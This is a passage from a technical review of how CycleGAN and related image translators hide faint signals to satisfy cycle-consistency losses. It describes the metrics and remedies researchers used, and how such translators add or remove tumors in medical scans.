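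The noise test shows that the return map fails without the faint signal. The attack is stronger evidence that the return map does not rely on the visible map, because it shows that the signal can override the visible roads and buildings. But the attacker's signal comes from an optimization procedure and need not resemble the one the forward map produces.

Chu and colleagues argue that CycleGAN's training produces hidden signals in much the same way. The cycle-consistency loss for photographs, ‖F(G(x)) − x‖, has almost the same form as the attack objective. The attack adjusts the pixels of one map, while training adjusts the parameters of the forward generator G so that it produces suitable maps for every photograph. They describe training as a continual adversarial attack on the return generator F. Since gradient descent can find such maps directly, they consider it nearly certain that G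 learns to produce them too.

In an ordinary attack, the target network stays fixed or its developers try to make it more resistant. In CycleGAN, training also changes the return map to reduce the same loss, which it can do by making the map respond more strongly to faint signals. Chu and colleagues call this cooperation. As evidence, they report that the change needed for a convincing attack shrank as training went on. They also note that in earlier studies, the same attack on variational autoencoders, which also reconstruct their input, had required noticeable changes.

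### Hidden signals and correct maps

V measures how much the return map depends on fine detail, not whether the street map people see is correct. A street map can contain a hidden signal and still show every road in the right place. A wrong pairing that swaps lakes and parks could have a low V, because it could use bold colors that survive noise instead of a hidden signal.

Chu and colleagues could also have graded the maps, because the dataset pairs each photograph with a matching map. Its training set has 1,096 such pairs, according to *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The workshop paper doesn't include that comparison, so it shows that an accurate round trip is poor evidence of a good map, but not how good the maps were. Its sensitivity curve also comes from one dataset and one 2017 architecture. Later researchers developed honesty and noise metrics from this work.

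Hidden signals also occur in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues describe models that turn a map into a satellite image and back, and restore the correct town names even though the satellite image looks normal and has no visible lettering. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for correct town names than for the texture of a lawn.

### The same test on kidney tissue

*Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings* (Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2021) applied the noise test to microscope images of kidney tissue. Pathologists stain tissue to make particular structures visible. CD68 marks macrophages, a type of immune cell, and CD34 marks the lining of blood vessels. PAS, a routine kidney stain, highlights other structures and doesn't specifically mark either. The researchers trained one CycleGAN to translate between CD68 and PAS and another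 between CD34 and PAS, using tissue from four patients.

A round trip from CD68 to PAS and back should restore every macrophage to its original position, although a correct PAS image doesn't contain enough information to locate them all. When Vasiljević and colleagues added noise to the PAS image before the return step, macrophages appeared in different positions while the underlying tissue structure stayed the same. Stronger noise caused larger changes, and different random samples of noise at the same strength produced different arrangements. The blood-vessel markers behaved similarly.

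The weakest noise in these tests had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about six levels out of 256. Noise at some of the stronger settings would have been plainly visible, so those results are weaker evidence about imperceptible signals. The evidence for the moving markers is also mostly pictures, without a curve like the one for V.

Some indirect numerical evidence supports the claim that the tissue structure stays in place. Vasiljević and colleagues used the disturbed round trips to create extra training images for a network that outlines glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, and kept the original outlines as the correct answers. If the noise had moved the glomeruli, those answers would have been wrong and the network would probably have done worse. Instead, its F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of its detections, rose from 0.853 to 0.878 for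 CD68 and from 0.888 to 0.903 for CD34 when they used all the training data.

After the disturbance, the return map still drew macrophages in plausible places. This makes sense because the discriminator had learned from real CD68 images, which contain macrophages, and could easily have identified an image without any as generated. A realistic returned image therefore doesn't show that the return map has recovered the original content. The researchers leave open whether the new marker positions have any physical meaning.

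*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) reports a similar effect in generated images of cell nuclei, where seemingly empty regions contain information. Researchers train other networks on such images and use the input mask, which marks the nuclei, as the correct answer. If the forward map stores part of the mask in a hidden signal, the visible image may no longer match the mask, and networks trained on it would then learn from incorrect labels.

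### Diffusion and flow-matching translators

Many newer image translators use flow matching or diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in a series of steps. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Chu and colleagues' noise test on either kind of translator trained with a cycle-consistency loss. Wu and colleagues left diffusion models to future research in 2024.

Recent training methods still create an incentive to hide information. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) trains an editor for driving scenes with a loss that compares the original and returned images pixel by pixel and with LPIPS. The same network makes and reverses the edit, so the two steps are not independent. *CycleDiff* (2025) also combines cycles with diffusion models for unpaired translation.

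Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrap Your Generator*, train a flow-matching editor without paired examples. In one case, the editor changes the background behind three parrots from a canopy to a forest. The reverse edit must then restore the original canopy, but a correct forest image doesn't show what that canopy looked like. The researchers acknowledge that editing inevitably loses some information. The cycle-consistency loss still penalizes the editor for failing to restore it, which rewards the editor for hiding the missing details in the forest image.

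Their training method might make a hidden code harder to learn, because the return step receives a finished image from a slowly updated copy of the editor, while the training signal passes through a rougher, one-step prediction from the current editor. This is only a conjecture, since the experiments in the main text evaluate the edited images without disturbing them before the return step.

Those experiments do reveal a different shortcut. When Tewel and colleagues removed the regularization loss that makes the editor follow instructions, the editor began to copy its input. A language model's rating of edit success fell from 8.3 to 0.6, while its rating of source preservation rose from 7.6 to 9.8. When they instead removed only the cycle-consistency loss, edit success rose from 8.3 to 9.0 and preservation fell from 7.6 to 7.2.

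Standard measures can expose copying but were not designed to find hidden signals. *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (2024) evaluates a diffusion-based translator using FID and a measure of structural change. A high FID with little structural change suggests that the translator barely altered the input. Neither measure tests whether a return map could recover the source image from faint details in the output.

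Systems that hide images on purpose offer indirect evidence about what diffusion models can do. In *CRoSS*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to turn a secret image into noise under one text prompt, then turn that noise into a different image under another. The recipient reverses both steps. The method works because the diffusion process is nearly reversible, and it needs no additional training. The researchers compared it with networks trained to hide one image inside another, measuring how accurately each method recovered the secret after various disturbances. The table gives PSNR in decibels; a lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

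| Method | Undisturbed | Noise of strength 10 | JPEG quality 80 | JPEG quality 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiNet | 42.98 | 12.91 | 13.23 | 7.03 |
| RIIS | 43.78 | 26.03 | 27.02 | 22.03 |
| CRoSS | 23.79 | 21.89 | 23.51 | 21.74 |

HiNet hides one image inside another. Like CycleGAN, it recovers images very accurately until noise or JPEG compression ruins the recovery. RIIS also hides images this way, but it was trained on degraded images and recovers much more after the same disturbances. A hidden signal can therefore be made to withstand noise and compression, so a translator that passes Chu and colleagues' tests may still contain one.

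CRoSS starts with a much less accurate reconstruction but loses little accuracy when its output is disturbed. One reason may be that the information is visible in the output. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Secret-Stego Dissimilarity as a Design Axis*, found that the outputs of CRoSS and a similar diffusion method often keep the outlines and layout of the secret image. The recipient of a CRoSS image also has the prompt that describes the secret, which guides the return step. The robust round trip of CRoSS is therefore not evidence that it hides a robust signal.

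Xu and colleagues built a diffusion-based system whose outputs look much less like the secret image than those of CRoSS. The average LPIPS distance between output and secret was 0.87, compared with 0.48 for CRoSS, and the secret was recovered about as accurately (19.1 and 19.0 dB, respectively). When Xu and colleagues removed the additional network they had trained, recovery improved slightly, to 19.6 dB, but the output resembled the secret more and matched the intended image less well. Diffusion models can therefore carry a recoverable image inside a very different one when an additional network is trained to do so. Researchers have not yet tested whether ordinary cycle-consistency training produces the same result.

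## Measuring and removing hidden signals

Chu and colleagues discovered CycleGAN's hidden signals but did not test whether the signals make translations worse. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019), Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko measured the signals, changed the training to discourage them, and checked the translations against known correct ones.

Their main dataset consists of frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, each with a label map colored by type of object. They trained the systems on 7,500 frames without the pairing information and tested them on 2,500 others. Turning a frame into a label map is a many-to-one task, because the label map doesn't show the color of a car or the texture of a road. In one example, CycleGAN labeled a car partly as building and partly as tree, but the return step still restored the car.

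### Honesty, sensitivity and an independent inverse

The honesty measure relies on a correct label map containing only certain colors. Bashkirova and colleagues translate a frame into a label map and then replace each pixel's color with the nearest legal one. For example, if the legal gray for roads is 128 and a road in the translated map contains shades of 127, 129 and 130, all three become 128. This keeps the road but removes anything the small differences encoded. They then run the return step on both versions of the label map and measure how far each returned frame is from the real one. The honesty score is the error with the cleaned map minus the error with the untouched map, averaged over the test images.

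They call this *quantized reconstruction honesty*, but "honesty gap" is a clearer name, because a lower value is better. A gap near zero means that the faint variations in color did not help the return map. However, the measure can miss some codes, because cleaning removes only illegal shades. A code made of stray pixels in legal colors would survive. The measure also requires a fixed set of colors, which photographs don't have.

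The sensitivity measure extends Chu and colleagues' noise test. Bashkirova and colleagues calculate the mean squared difference between the images returned with and without noise, repeat this for noise strengths from 0 to 0.2, and take the area under the resulting curve. The number has no natural scale, so it is useful mainly for comparing systems on the same dataset.

The opposite direction, from label map to frame, needs a different test because many frames fit one label map, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the real frame would penalize correct answers. Bashkirova and colleagues therefore trained pix2pix, a translator that learns from paired examples, to turn real frames into label maps. They ran it on the frames generated by the unpaired systems and on the corresponding real frames, then compared the two sets of label maps. Because pix2pix produced both sets, the comparison partly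 allows for its mistakes. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that both maps assign to a class divided by the area that at least one assigns to it.

Here pix2pix is an *independent inverse*, meaning a return map trained apart from the forward map, so the two cannot have agreed on a private code. If CycleGAN generates a frame without a visible car, pix2pix has no way to read the car from a hidden signal. But pix2pix is a weak judge on this dataset, where its own class accuracy is only 0.404. (Class accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly for each type of object, averaged over the types.)

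### Training with noise or a guess discriminator

One of the two remedies adds random noise z to the translated image during training, before the return step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} = \|F(G(x) + z) - x\|_1$$

Noise about as strong as the hidden signal scrambles it and keeps the reconstruction error high, so the forward map gains little by encoding a faint signal. Bashkirova and colleagues chose the weakest noise that made the reconstructed frames lose details a label map shouldn't carry, such as road texture. For the street scenes, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.06, or about eight levels out of 256.

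A code can survive this kind of noise by spreading its signal over many pixels. Averaging 100 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of ten, from eight levels to less than one, so a shift of two levels across a patch of 10 by 10 pixels could still reach the return map. Such a code would carry much less information than one that uses every pixel separately.

The other remedy is a *guess discriminator*, an extra network that receives the original frame and the returned frame in random order and must identify the returned one. The two generators learn to make this difficult. Bashkirova and colleagues argue that an ordinary discriminator struggles to detect hidden signals because it never receives a real and a generated image with the same content. The guess discriminator receives such a pair, but both images are frames, and the hidden signal is in the label map. If a system used a hidden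 signal to restore every frame exactly, the two images would be identical and the guess discriminator would have nothing to detect, so it is not obvious why this remedy should work.

### Less hiding, slightly better label maps

The table shows results for the street scenes. Class accuracy measures the label maps, and the pix2pix score measures frames generated from label maps. UNIT encodes images from both domains in a shared compact representation, and MUNIT extends it by separating content from style. Bashkirova and colleagues added a cycle-consistency loss to MUNIT.

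| System | Class accuracy | Honesty gap | Noise sensitivity | IoU judged by pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 447 | 0.203 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.240 | 9.2 | 94 | 0.230 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 | 213 | 0.208 |
| UNIT | 0.075 | 6.4 | 362 | 0.063 |
| MUNIT with cycle-consistency loss | 0.126 | 2.5 | 245 | 0.173 |
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 0.404 | – | – | – |

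Training with noise reduced the honesty gap by two thirds and the sensitivity by almost four fifths. But accuracy rose only from 0.226 to 0.240, about 8% of the difference between CycleGAN and pix2pix. The hidden signal therefore seems to account for little of CycleGAN's inaccuracy on this task. Wrong pairings are one possible cause of the rest, and training with noise does not prevent them. Chance could also explain part of the improvement, since it is small and the accuracies come without any measure of variation between training runs.

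UNIT had a small honesty gap but by far the lowest accuracy, so a small gap does not mean that a system is accurate. The gap is the difference between two errors, so it will be small when the return map restores frames poorly from both versions of the label map. UNIT was also nearly four times as sensitive to noise as the CycleGAN trained with noise, even though its honesty gap was smaller. This sensitivity may partly reflect general fragility, because UNIT also reacted strongly to noise in the opposite direction, where the intermediate frame has room to show everything in the label map visibly.

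The sensitivity measure favors the noise remedy because that remedy trains the return map on the same kind of disturbance the measure applies. The honesty gap disturbs the label map in a different way, so it is better evidence that the remedy reduced hiding.

The models also differed in the weight they gave the cycle-consistency loss, and a lower weight reduces the reward for hiding information. The ordinary CycleGAN used a weight of 10 in both directions, while the version with noise used 5 and 3, and the version with the guess discriminator used 1.5 and 1. The lower weights could explain part of the drop in hiding, especially with the guess discriminator. They probably don't explain the higher accuracy on their own, because Bashkirova and colleagues report that the ordinary CycleGAN gave unreliable translations with lower weights.

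The experiment with aerial photographs and street maps gives a cleaner comparison for noise, because the weights were the same with and without it. With noise, accuracy again rose slightly, from 0.233 to 0.242, compared with 0.301 for pix2pix. The honesty gap fell from 21.8 to 12.3, but sensitivity fell only from 251 to 222.

### Hidden signals in a one-to-one task

Bashkirova and colleagues also tested a one-to-one task, in which each image has one correct counterpart. They trained CycleGAN to replace one human figure with another in computer-generated images. Both figures performed the same 20 actions, with the same backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, so the correct counterpart of each image shows the other figure in the same pose and place.

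CycleGAN's return step was still sensitive to faint noise. Training with noise, using the same loss weights, reduced the sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and the mean squared error of the translation by about a third, from 32.5 to 22.2. This drop in error looks like a larger benefit than in the many-to-one tasks, although the measures are not directly comparable. The guess discriminator, with lower loss weights, reduced the sensitivity to 2.4 and the error to 23.6. A visible translation could in principle have carried everything the return step needed in this task, so the result suggests that training can settle on a hidden code simply because it is easier to learn.

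### A round-trip score that hardly moved

In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (2022), Löhdefink and Fingscheidt measured the label maps and the round trip separately. They trained a CycleGAN on Cityscapes, a dataset of real street photographs, to turn photographs into label maps and back. Unlike Bashkirova and colleagues, they also trained the forward map directly on the correct label maps, so pairing was less of a problem.

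Their forward map gives each pixel 20 scores, one per class, and the return map receives all of them. During training, they rounded the scores to a few levels or added Gaussian noise before passing them to the return map. With 2-bit rounding, each score can take only four values. The table compares the mean IoU of the label maps with the accuracy of the returned photographs.

| Disturbance during training | Label maps (mean IoU, %) | Returned photographs (PSNR, dB) |
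|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 25.37 |
| 4-bit rounding | 43.3 | 25.54 |
| 2-bit rounding | 45.1 | 25.30 |
| 1-bit rounding | 7.7 | 24.38 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 39.5 | 18.74 |

The best and worst label maps in the table differ by 37 percentage points, but their round-trip scores differ by less than 1 dB. The strongest noise lowered the round-trip score by more than 6 dB but left the label maps about as good as before. A researcher who chose among these systems by the returned photographs would have learned almost nothing about the label maps.

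The round trip may have still worked after 1-bit rounding because even this coarsest rounding left room for much more information than the label. Twenty scores of one bit each can carry 20 bits per pixel, close to the 24 in an ordinary color photograph, while naming one of 20 classes takes fewer than five. This calculation doesn't show that the network used the extra room.

The same network trained without a round trip reached 40.2%, so adding the cycle-consistency loss helped only after Löhdefink and Fingscheidt had disturbed the hidden channel. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Results with Gaussian noise ranged from 38.7% to 42.1% with no steady trend as the noise got stronger, which suggests that separate training runs can differ by a few points. The baseline was also weak. It detected no traffic signs, trucks, buses or trains, perhaps because the researchers had reduced the resolution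 to fit their hardware. Rounding to 2 bits recovered all four classes.

### Denoisers and filters

Random noise can damage useful detail along with the hidden signal. In *Reducing Steganography in Cycle-Consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) instead put a denoising network between the two generators to remove faint, fine-grained patterns before the return step. They used the system to turn daytime driving scenes into night scenes, then trained an object-labeling network on those images. It performed better than networks trained on images from an ordinary CycleGAN, MUNIT or another translator, DRIT.

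*Focus on Content not Noise* compares a denoiser and Gaussian noise with a simpler filter on microscope images of cell nuclei. The forward map turns a mask of elliptical nuclei into an artificial microscope image, and the return step turns that image back into a mask. Before the return step, the filter splits the image into coarse and fine patterns using the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG does, and deletes the finest half. In a severe case without any remedy, the generated image showed only one nucleus, yet the return step restored nearly the whole mask.

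The researchers used the generated images to train a second network to find nuclei, and tested it on real images. The table shows the F1 score in percent on the more varied of their two datasets. A predicted nucleus counted as correct if its IoU with the real one reached 0.5 or, under the stricter rule, 0.75. The ± figures show the variation over three repetitions.

| Remedy | F1, IoU of 0.5 | F1, IoU of 0.75 |
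|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 |
| Filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 |
| Denoiser | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 |

The denoiser only partly removed the signal, and some nuclei that were missing from the generated image still appeared in the returned mask. Gaussian noise seemed to remove it, but training became unstable and some repetitions apparently failed. The filter gave the most consistent results, and the researchers saw no remaining signs of hidden information. On the second dataset, where the images were more uniform and hidden information was less of a problem, the filter raised the stricter F1 score from 77.3 to 85.7.

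None of the remedies, including the filter, made the nuclei in the generated image match those in the original mask. After filtering, however, the returned mask described the generated image accurately, so the researchers used the returned mask, rather than the original, as the correct answer when they trained the second network.

### Faces that lose their wrinkles

Face editors hide details that should be visible in the output. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, used StarGAN, an editor trained with a cycle-consistency loss, to add eyeglasses to a portrait. The edited face had glasses but had lost its wrinkles and moles. When the researchers then used the editor to remove the glasses, almost all of the details came back. If they requested a different change in the second step, the editor still tended to return the original portrait, so the hidden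 signal could override the instruction.

Gao and colleagues tried to disrupt the hidden code by altering the edited face before the return step and applying the same kind of alteration to the original portrait used for comparison. They tested horizontal flips, color and contrast changes, affine transformations (rotating, shifting and scaling) and random noise. The model still hid the details when they used flips, color changes or affine transformations. One likely reason is that these alterations change neighboring pixels together. If a faint pattern next to a mole encodes the mole, flipping the image moves both to the other side, and changing the contrast makes the pattern stronger or weaker without erasing it.

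Noise reduced the hiding somewhat, though the evidence for this comes mainly from example images. The edited faces still lacked fine detail, and their FID was 6.06, compared with 5.15 to 5.49 for the other alterations. Gao and colleagues also passed each face through the editor twice with no edit requested and measured the difference between the first result and the second. Noise had the largest error of the four alterations on this measure.

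Their own solution extracts fine detail from the input and feeds it directly into the last part of the generator, so the generator doesn't need to encode it elsewhere. An additional discriminator checks that the edited face contains realistic fine detail. The FID fell to 4.04, and a classifier found the requested attribute in 97.5% of edits. This approach suits faces because a correct edit keeps the wrinkles. In a street map, the same connection could add rooftop texture that doesn't belong there.

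### Loosening or dropping the round trip

*Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) changes the requirement that creates the incentive to hide information. When the system turns a photograph of a shoe into a line drawing, it also produces a short code for properties that the drawing lacks, such as color, and the return map receives both. Using a random code instead produces a different shoe from the same drawing. Almahairi and colleagues repeated the noise test on the drawings and found their system more robust than a version of CycleGAN that received random codes but could not infer the right one.

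They also found an easy way to expose the hidden signal in that simpler version. The model produced five different shoes when given a real line drawing and five random codes, but it produced the same shoe all five times when given a drawing it had made itself, so its own drawings must have contained something that real drawings lack. Wu and colleagues later moved the hidden information into an explicit internal channel so that they could separate it from the rest.

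In *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, Park, Efros and colleagues (2020) dropped the return map, arguing that a one-to-one relationship between domains is often too restrictive. Their method, CUT, compares small patches of the output with patches of the input. A patch from a generated zebra's head should match the patch at the same position on the input horse's head better than it matches patches from the horse's legs or the grass. This matching requires much less information about the input than reconstruction does. Picking the right patch out of 256, for example, takes only eight bits.

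On Cityscapes, the models turned label maps into photographs. A separate object-labeling network recovered the correct label for 68.8% of pixels in CUT's photographs, compared with 55.9% in CycleGAN's. CUT's FID was 56.4, compared with CycleGAN's 76.3. So the round trip wasn't needed to keep objects in the right place. But Park and colleagues note that their loss and the cycle-consistency loss both aim to make the output depend more on the input. That dependence doesn't guarantee correct content. In their failure cases, CUT painted zebra stripes on the background behind a horse in an unusual pose and gave an animal a tongue that wasn't in the input. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) reports that CUT can also turn one type of object into another when the two image collections contain different proportions of each type.

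### Current practice

The cycle-consistency loss remains common, particularly in medical imaging. *From Pixels to Pathology* (2025) says that most methods for converting one tissue stain into another without paired images build on CycleGAN. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026) still calls CycleGAN the most common choice for adapting images from one domain to another, but says that CUT often adds less false content and preserves tissue structure better.

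Newer types of model also use the cycle-consistency loss. *Di$^2$CycleSB* (2026) applies a cyclic constraint to night photographs in a Schrödinger bridge, a model that learns a gradual random path between two collections of images. *UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one flow-matching model for both directions. Adding the loss to its basic version improved the average FID over ten tasks from 69.9 to 61.7. This is evidence that the loss can help make outputs realistic, but FID doesn't test whether an output matches its input. Paired references exist for one of the tasks, turning aerial photographs into street maps, but Zhou and colleagues compare the systems on it by FID and a similar measure of realism.

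Other recent systems avoid the round trip. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge*, Liu, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use a vision model that responds to shapes and largely ignores differences in appearance. For each domain, they train a separate generator to produce images from the vision model's description. To translate a magnetic resonance image into a CT scan, they describe the magnetic resonance image with the vision model and pass the description to the CT generator. The two generators never train together, so they cannot develop a shared code.

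Liu and colleagues compared the results with real CT scans of the same patients. Their method reached a PSNR of 23.2 dB, versus 18.9 dB for CycleGAN and 22.7 and 23.0 dB for two methods trained on paired images. But dropping the round trip doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) warns that both CycleGAN and CUT, which has no round trip, can produce a realistic stain that marks the wrong parts of the tissue.

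## Checking translations against known answers

Zhu and colleagues evaluated CycleGAN without relying on the round trip. They asked people whether its images looked real and, where paired references existed, measured whether the content was correct. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Looking real and being correct

The human test used aerial photographs and street maps. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw pairs of images, one real and one generated, and clicked on the one they thought was real. After 10 practice pairs with feedback, each person judged 40 more, and 25 people tested each system. Perfect fakes would fool people half the time. CycleGAN's aerial photographs fooled them in 26.8% of trials and its street maps in 23.2%, while none of the four other unpaired methods exceeded 2.6%.

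The participants did not compare a street map with the photograph it came from, so a realistic map that didn't match its photograph would have counted as a success. At a higher resolution, CycleGAN's street maps fooled people in 16.5% of trials and pix2pix's in only 8.5%, although pix2pix had learned from correct pairs. Yet pix2pix was more accurate when Bashkirova and colleagues tested both on the same task. The two studies used separately trained models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the more convincing maps were less accurate.

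For the Cityscapes street scenes, Zhu and colleagues used the *FCN score*, which relies on an existing fully convolutional network (FCN) that labels objects in images. CycleGAN turns a label map into a photograph, the FCN labels every pixel of that photograph, and the score measures how well those labels match the original map. This is also a round trip, but the FCN was trained separately from CycleGAN, so it cannot decode a signal hidden in the photograph. In the other direction, from photograph to label map, Zhu and colleagues compared the output directly with the known label map for that photograph.

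They also trained versions of CycleGAN with one of its two losses removed:

| Training | Label map to photograph: pixel accuracy | Class accuracy | Photograph to label map: pixel accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-consistency loss alone | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Both (CycleGAN) | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

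The version with only the cycle-consistency loss had no objective except restoring its input, and its outputs did not resemble the target domain. Its class accuracy for label maps was 0.05. If there are 20 classes, a system would get about the same score by giving every pixel the same label.

With the adversarial loss alone, the network produced the same label map for every photograph. It still got 53% of the pixels right, presumably because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. The class accuracy of 0.11 is more informative. Adding the cycle-consistency loss doubled it to 0.22, so the round trip did help connect the label maps to the photographs, but this was still only about half of pix2pix's class accuracy.

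Applying the cycle-consistency loss in only one direction often made training unstable, and the translator for the other direction tended to give the same output for every input. In the worst case, pixel accuracy for label maps fell to 0.01.

### Tumors that appear and disappear

The photographs and label maps in Cityscapes show the same kinds of street, but medical image collections often differ in content, for example when one hospital contributes mostly healthy patients. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested what happens when one collection contains more tumors than the other.

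They trained networks to turn FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans, using synthetic images with paired references from the BRATS2013 dataset. Half of the 1,700 image slices contained a tumor. They set aside 300 slices for testing and built the training sets from the rest. For CycleGAN, they kept tumors in half of the FLAIR training images and varied the share in the T1 training images across 11 values from 0% to 100%, training a new model for each value.

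They trained two other kinds of model at the same 11 shares, making 33 models in all. One was a conditional GAN, which learns from pairs and whose discriminator receives the input along with the output. The other also learned from pairs, but it minimized the average pixel error and had no discriminator.

A separate classifier, standing in for a doctor, then decided whether each translated test scan contained a tumor. If the translations were faithful, the diagnoses would not depend on the share of tumor scans in the T1 training collection. With CycleGAN, the proportion of test scans diagnosed with tumors rose with that share. CycleGAN removed tumors from patients' scans when the collection had none, and added tumors to scans of healthy brains when every scan in the collection had one.

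The classifier was only 80% accurate on the test set, so its counts are not exact rates. But the same classifier graded all 33 models, and its mistakes alone are unlikely to rise in step with the training share. It also missed some of the damage. It correctly labeled some scans as tumors every time, even though the tumor faded when the training share was low and grew when the share was high. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so the size of the effect at any given share is uncertain.

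The adversarial loss encourages CycleGAN to make these changes. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 FLAIR scans show a tumor, but only 20% of the real T1 scans do. A faithful translator would produce 500 T1 scans with tumors, and the discriminator could learn that a scan with a tumor is more likely to be generated. To match the 20% rate in the real T1 scans, the translator must remove the tumors from 300 scans.

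This can happen despite the cycle-consistency loss, which requires the return step to restore the 300 missing tumors. The forward map can erase a visible tumor but keep a faint record that the return step can use to restore it. The return step can also remove an added tumor if some mark distinguishes it from a real one. Cohen and colleagues cite the hidden signals that Chu and colleagues found, but they did not disturb the translated scans to look for such signals, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

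Results from their other models also suggest that distribution matching is the cause. The network without a discriminator showed the least bias, and it failed mainly on tumors when its training images contained none. The conditional GAN gave steadier diagnoses than CycleGAN, but its pixel error still varied with the share of tumors. The comparison is not entirely fair to CycleGAN, because the paired models always had the same share of tumors in both collections.

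Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated scans directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other networks. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, repeats the warning and suggests adding a reconstruction loss for regions that experts have marked, such as tumors.

### Putting the hidden signal to use

Wu and colleagues adapted the tumor experiment and added two map datasets to measure how often translators invent objects. They call a type of object *unmatchable* if it appears in the target domain but has no counterpart in the source. For example, place names are unmatchable when a translator turns aerial photographs into maps. Real maps contain names, so the adversarial loss rewards the translator for inventing them.

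StegoGAN uses CycleGAN's tendency to hide information to identify features of one kind of image that have no counterpart in the other. It has a separate internal channel for information that CycleGAN would have to hide in an aerial photograph, such as a map's place names.

As before, G turns photographs into maps and F turns maps into photographs. Each consists of an encoder, which converts an image into internal features, and a decoder, which converts features into an image. Let z be the features that F's encoder extracts from a real map. A small network M gives each feature a score between 0 (it has a counterpart in photographs) and 1 (it has none). The generated photograph and the returned map are then

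$$\hat{x} = F_{\text{dec}}\big((1-M(z)) \odot z\big), \qquad \hat{y} = G_{\text{dec}}\big(G_{\text{enc}}(\hat{x}+\epsilon) + M(z) \odot z\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries. The photograph contains only the matchable features, and the unmatchable ones go directly to the return step. The weak noise ε is there to destroy anything still hidden in the photograph. A penalty on M's scores discourages the system from sending everything through the separate channel.

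When StegoGAN translates a real photograph during training, it adds unmatchable features taken from a real map. The result can include that map's place names, so G can pass the discriminator without generating false ones. G also makes a second translation without the added features, and another loss penalizes differences between the two versions wherever M detects no unmatchable content. After training, StegoGAN produces only the version without added features.

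In all three datasets, the source training images and the test images lacked the unmatchable object, so any such object in the output was false. The brain-scan dataset had 800 healthy source scans and 800 target scans, and 60% of the target scans had tumors. A pretrained detector then checked the translations of 335 healthy scans for tumors. The table shows the results for four of the six systems. SRUNIT trains the translation to withstand small changes in the input, and RMSE is the root mean square error against the paired reference.

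| System | False tumor pixels per 10,000 | False tumor rate by instance | RMSE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.9 | 22.7 | 39.9 | 89.8 |
| CUT | 17.0 | 23.0 | 39.8 | 103.9 |
| SRUNIT | 15.1 | 21.8 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| StegoGAN | 1.1 | 4.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 |

CUT has no round trip, but it produced false tumors about as often as CycleGAN. This supports the view that distribution matching causes the false tumors and the cycle-consistency loss merely fails to prevent them. FID would not have revealed the problem either, since SRUNIT and StegoGAN had almost the same FID even though SRUNIT produced about 14 times as many false tumor pixels. The tumor detector makes mistakes, so some of the tumors it found may not have looked like tumors to a radiologist.

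In the street-map dataset, none of the aerial photographs showed highways, while the share of training maps with highways varied from 0% to 65%. Highways are always the same orange on these maps, so false ones are easy to count. StegoGAN produced no false highways at any of these percentages, while the other systems produced more as the percentage rose. When the training maps had no highways, StegoGAN performed about as well as CycleGAN.

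For the place names, Wu and colleagues built a dataset from French aerial images and two versions of each map, one with names and one without. StegoGAN's RMSE was 22.5, compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN. Only 15.1% of CycleGAN's pixels were within two levels (out of 256) of the correct color, but 57.6% were within five. For CUT, the figures were 46.7% and 55.8%. CycleGAN therefore had many more pixels than CUT with errors too small to see. A hidden signal would cause this, but so would a slight tint across the whole map.

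StegoGAN's results depend on the weight of the penalty on M. On the street maps, a weight of 0.3 gave no false highways, but at 0.6 false highways covered 19.1 of every 10,000 pixels. A weight of 0.1 left few false highways but raised the FID from 77 to 254, because the system treated too much of the map as unmatchable and lost detail. Choosing the weight is therefore difficult without test images whose correct translation is known. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as unmatchable is partly subjective.

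### Virtual stains that pathologists accept

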